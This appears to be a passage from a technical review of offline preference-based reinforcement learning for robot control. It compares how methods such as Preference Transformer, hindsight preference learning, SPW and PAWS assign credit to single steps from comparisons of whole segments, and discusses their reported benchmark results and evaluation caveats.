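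*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proposes a compromise called BRIDGE. It first learns a policy by imitating expert demonstrations. It then tries new behaviour and collects preferences, using only policies whose predicted trajectories stay close to those of the imitation policy. The permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

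They measure the cost of online learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds of comparisons. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, their bound is

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

where γ is the smallest probability above zero with which the expert visits any part of the task. If T = 1,000, increasing the demonstrations from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the first term by a factor of about eight. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone.

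The guarantee assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal expert, so it does not cover the mixed logs common in offline learning. Staying close to an expert also does not rule out accidents. BRIDGE measures closeness by Hellinger distance. When that distance is scaled to a maximum of 1, a policy within 0.1 of the imitation policy can still, in about 2 per cent of runs, produce trajectories that the imitation policy never would.

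## Credit for single steps when people compare whole segments (2023–2026)

An offline learner must work out which actions mattered from people's comparisons of whole segments alone, whereas an online learner can test actions by trying them. Most methods turn these comparisons into scores for single steps.

Suppose people compare a two-step segment whose total score is 2 with a segment whose total is 0. The table shows three ways to divide the 2 between the steps, and the resulting weights on the two actions at β = 1.

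| Step scores | Predicted preference | Weights exp(score/β) | Product of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 7.4, 1 | 7.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 2.7, 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 3, −1 | 0.88 | 20.1, 0.37 | 7.4 |

The comparison cannot distinguish the rows, but the policy would copy the second action seven times as strongly under the second row as under the third. In-sample learning does not fix this, because both steps are in the log.

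Learning a value function fixes part of this problem. If the recording ends after these two steps and there is no discount, Q for the first step is 2 in every row, because Q adds up the rewards from that step onward. Q for the second step is still 0, 1 or −1, depending on the row.

Shorter segments leave fewer ways to divide the total among steps, but they give people less to judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of full trajectories and suggests that the harder credit assignment may have caused the noise in its results.

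### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues replaced the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum:

score(ξ) = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ depends on all steps up to t, and the importance weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. The weights are positive and sum to 1. In recordings from a large maze, they rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

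Policy training does not use these importance weights. To label the log, Preference Transformer takes the most recent steps, up to the length of a training segment, and outputs only the reward r̂ₜ for the last one. Suppose two steps each have a reward of 2, but their importance weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first step counts nine times as much towards the predicted preference, but the offline learner receives two equal rewards. Kim and colleagues leave the use of importance weights in policy training to future work.

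*PrefO2O* (2026) also uses a sliding window, but it gives the whole window's score to the newest step. The reward model therefore always scores inputs of the same length as its training segments, although each step's reward also reflects the steps before it.

Kim and colleagues judged 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves and trained every policy with implicit Q-learning. Each score below is an average over four datasets in one domain. The third column is for a recurrent network whose rewards depend on earlier steps but are all weighted equally.

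| Domain | True reward | Single-step reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The simpler models did better on some easy tasks when a program supplied the labels. The program preferred whichever segment had the higher true return, as the plain sum assumes. It often disagreed with the human judges, partly because it did not account for the robot's direction. Tests with such labels can therefore fail to reveal the credit problem.

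Preference Transformer had mixed results in later comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Meta-World, it scored higher than the older method OPRL on a basketball task (80.7 to 11.7) but lower on bin picking (31.9 to 82.0).

### Rewards that depend on the outcome

People who watch a gamble succeed may prefer that recording even if the gamble was a bad idea. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and to a bad state otherwise. A safe action always leads to a neutral state and is better on average. The example includes four comparisons, in which the good outcome beats the neutral one twice and the bad one once, and the neutral outcome beats the bad one once.

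They fitted the ordinary reward model to these comparisons 500 times from different random starting points. Every fitted model predicted all the labels correctly, but almost half rated the risky action above the safe one.

For example, the labels fit a reward of 1 for the risky action, 1 for the good state, −3 for the bad state and 0 for both steps of the safe route. A policy weighted directly by these rewards would copy the risky action. A learner that first computes Q would get 1 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.6 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so it would choose the safe one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the policy stage may still find the right action even when the rewards are ranked wrongly.

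Their method, hindsight preference learning, fits a reward that depends on the action and on the next k steps. In the example, the risky action might earn 2 when the good state follows and −2 when the bad one does. To label the log, the method averages this reward over likely futures sampled from a generative model of the unlabelled recordings. This gives 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6, so the risky action's label is now lower than the safe action's. However, the sampled futures reflect what the behaviour policy usually did next, so a good action will get a low reward if that policy usually followed it with bad ones.

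On four locomotion datasets with human labels, hindsight preference learning averaged 90.0, Preference Transformer 80.6 and the ordinary reward model 77.7, compared with 99.7 for the true reward. The ordinary model had averaged 62.4 on the same datasets in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and its score on one Hopper dataset rose from 11.6 to 64.3 in the new runs. Preference Transformer's average lead over the ordinary model shrank from 21 points to 3. Gao and colleagues found that choices such as how to normalise the rewards had a large effect, so much of the original lead may have come from the weak baseline.

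Hindsight preference learning gained the most on a robot-hand task with recordings of people turning a pen, where it scored 70.9 and the ordinary model scored 14.1. On a second pen dataset, hindsight preference learning scored 33.1, the ordinary model 13.8, and plain imitation of the preferred segments 31.1, so most of the improvement there did not require better credit assignment.

### Credit from a demonstration

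In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the ordinary model's rewards along a segment of a box-closing task and found them almost flat. Flat rewards can still fit the labels well. If each step of one 64-step segment gets 0.06 more reward than each step of the other, the totals differ by about 4, which is enough to predict the preference with 98 per cent confidence without showing which steps mattered.

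Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), takes the missing information from one expert demonstration. For each step of a compared segment, it finds the distance d to the most similar state–action pair in the demonstration. The step's importance weight is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/T) / Σ exp(−dⱼ/T)

where T is a separate temperature. With T = 0.7, two steps at distances of 0.2 and 1.6 get importance weights of 0.88 and 0.12. SPW then fits the reward model with the weighted sum Σ wₜ r̂ₜ, so a preference for this segment raises the first step's reward about seven times as strongly as the second's.

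The same formula applies to rejected segments, where it pushes down hardest on the steps most like the expert's, although the other steps are more likely to have caused the rejection. Preferred segments may offset this if they contain more expert-like steps overall.

The table shows average success rates on eight Meta-World tasks, all with implicit Q-learning as the policy learner. LiRE is the method based on ranked lists of segments.

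| Reward learning | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| Single-step reward model | 45% | 42% |
| LiRE | 54% | 56% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

SPW had the advantage of a demonstration, which the other three methods lacked. But imitating the demonstration alone succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts at sweeping, compared with 75 per cent for SPW with 200 comparisons. Other ways of combining the demonstration with preferences also did worse than SPW. For example, a policy that first imitated the demonstration and then learned from preferences succeeded in 19 per cent of sweeping attempts.

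With 200 human comparisons, SPW closed the box in 56 per cent of attempts and Preference Transformer in 19 per cent. On a second task, sweeping an object into a container, SPW succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts and Preference Transformer in 39 per cent.

### One weight for a whole segment

PAWS, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, makes it unnecessary to divide the credit. It trains a policy in three steps:

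1. Fit an advantage function to the comparisons with P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₀) = σ(A(ξ₁) − A(ξ₀)), where A(ξ) is the sum of A(s, a) over the segment.
2. Compute A(ξ) for every recorded segment and choose the temperature β.
3. Fit the policy by maximising Σ exp(A(ξ)/β) Σ log π(a | s), where the outer sum runs over segments and the inner one over the steps of each segment.

Every action in a segment therefore gets the same weight. In the two-step example, both actions get a weight of 7.4 no matter how the model divides the score between the steps, because the segment's weight is the product of the step weights.

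The weights come from solving the KL-constrained problem behind REPS for whole segments instead of single actions. The solution multiplies each segment's recorded frequency by exp(A(ξ)/β). A segment's probability under a policy is the product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities, and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so fitting the policy to the reweighted segments gives the objective in step 3.

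PAWS learns the advantage directly from the comparisons, without a recursion over next states, and updates the policy using only recorded actions. It therefore does not score unseen actions or rely on scores for single steps.

### Choosing the temperature

Small differences per step add up over a segment. If one 64-step segment is better than another by an average of 0.1 per step, their totals differ by 6.4, and at β = 1 the better segment gets about 600 times the weight. With a fixed temperature, the policy could easily end up copying only a handful of segments.

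Taranovic and colleagues instead fix the effective sample size and search for the β that produces it. Suppose four segments have advantages of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Their effective sample size is 1.4 at β = 1 and 3.5 at β = 5. A β of about 1.6 would make it 2, or half the segments. If the fitted advantages were all twice as large, β would double too and the weights would stay the same, so the user does not need to know the scale of the advantages.

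The main experiments used an effective sample size of 10 per cent for manipulation tasks and 30 per cent for locomotion. In a separate test of six settings on three manipulation tasks, 10 per cent worked best with 500 comparisons, but the best setting was considerably higher with 50, because 10 per cent of 50 is only five comparisons. The main manipulation results use 10 per cent for both numbers of comparisons, so they may understate how well PAWS can perform with little data.

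### Results on manipulation and locomotion

The table gives success rates averaged over ten Meta-World tasks and ten training runs. In one version of PAWS, a simple network scores each step separately before PAWS adds up the scores. In the other, a transformer scores each step in the context of its segment. The rows labelled "step weights" use the same kind of fitted advantage function but weight each action by its own score.

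| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| Step weights, simple network | 40 | 67 |
| Step weights, transformer | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |

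With 500 comparisons, PAWS led Preference Transformer by about 5 points. It did especially well at opening a door, where its two versions succeeded in 98 and 96 per cent of attempts, against 87 for Preference Transformer. Contrastive Preference Learning beat PAWS on the drawer task, 79 to 75, and on pressing a button, 87 to 84.

With 50 comparisons, the average lead was small and PAWS sometimes did worse than behavioural cloning. The transformer version opened the drawer in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent for behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning ignores preferences but still did better in the larger setting, so that setting must also have provided more behaviour to copy.

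Comparing the rows for step weights and segment weights isolates the effect of weighting whole segments. With 500 comparisons, switching from step weights to segment weights added 11 points with the simple network and 15 with the transformer. With 50, step weights did worse than plain imitation. But P-IQL and Preference Transformer also score single steps, and both did better than step weights with either number of comparisons. They add up the scores through a value function, which may cancel some of the errors. Segment weights therefore have a smaller advantage over a good method with a value function than over step weights.

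On four locomotion tasks with 500 comparisons, the simple-network version of PAWS had the highest average return. Its lead over P-IQL was small on Ant (882 to 847) and larger on HalfCheetah (1,450 to 1,031). Every episode lasted 250 steps even if the robot fell, so the length of a recording did not indicate its quality, unlike in the standard Hopper data.

### Why segment weights helped

Taranovic and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding a mismatch between training on segments and scoring single steps. To test this, they fitted a transformer to 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and then used progressively shorter pieces for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78.2 per cent with 64 steps to 75.8 with 32, 69.9 with 16 and 64.3 with 8.

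Unfamiliar input cannot be the whole cause, because the simple network also lost 11 points with step weights, even though it receives one step at a time in training. Its training does not determine how to divide the total score among the steps. Longer pieces also reduce the relative size of random errors. If every step of one segment is better than those of another by the same amount, and the errors in the scores are independent, the difference between the totals grows 64-fold over 64 steps while the typical error grows only 8-fold. Shorter update segments also lose this benefit.

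Another test measured whether the trained policies ranked the actions within a segment in the same order as the expert, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Policies trained with segment weights averaged 0.22, and those trained with step weights averaged 0.05. Both averages are low, and the correlation with segment weights was close to zero on two tasks. One of these was sweeping an object into a container, where PAWS succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts. PAWS evidently did not need to identify the good steps within a segment to produce a fairly good policy.

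### Labels from ten people

In a test on two tasks with comparisons from the ten volunteers, each training run used one person's 50 judgments, so the differences between runs include differences between people.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | PAWS, simple network | PAWS, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 44.7 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Door open | 73.6 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 82.2 |

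On the door task, the simple-network version of PAWS significantly outperformed every other method, although its lead over Preference Transformer was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. On the button task, only its lead over imitation remained significant after correction. The test therefore supports segment weights with real judges on the door task, but leaves their advantage over Preference Transformer on the button task unclear.

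### Conditions that favoured PAWS

Each reported success rate is a peak, as in the earlier tests of Contrastive Preference Learning. Taranovic and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each evaluation point, averaged the results over eight neighbouring points and reported the highest average. They evaluated PAWS every 250 training steps but the other methods every 5,000, so PAWS had more chances at a high score in a run of the same length. This should matter less for the comparison between PAWS and its step-weight variant. The paper's average returns can't show how much this affected the results, because they are identical for P-IQL and imitation on eight of the ten manipulation tasks, which looks like a copying error.

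Most of the labels came from the best of the four policies behind each dataset. A program summed the log-probabilities that this policy gave to the recorded actions in each segment and marked the segment with the higher sum as preferred. For the algorithm that trained the policy, these log-probabilities correspond to advantages, so the labels match the model that PAWS fits. Human judges may be less consistent and may give more weight to a few striking moments.

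The data also suited weighting whole segments, because all the actions in a segment came from a single policy and the four policies differed in skill. Their average success rates over the ten tasks were about 6, 40, 65 and 95 per cent. A learner could do well by recognising which segments came from the best policy and copying them whole. PAWS averaged 78 per cent, compared with 51 for the mixture of policies and 95 for the best one.

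Segment weights work less well when good and bad actions alternate. Suppose a robot grips the handle well, with an advantage of 3, and then pulls badly, with an advantage of −3. The total is zero, so at β = 1 PAWS gives both actions a weight of 1, the same weight it would give two mediocre actions. Accurate step weights would be 20 and 0.05. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better on such data, for example expert behaviour with independent noise added to each action, but they did not run that comparison. They suggest learning to adjust the weights within a segment, still guided by its total score.
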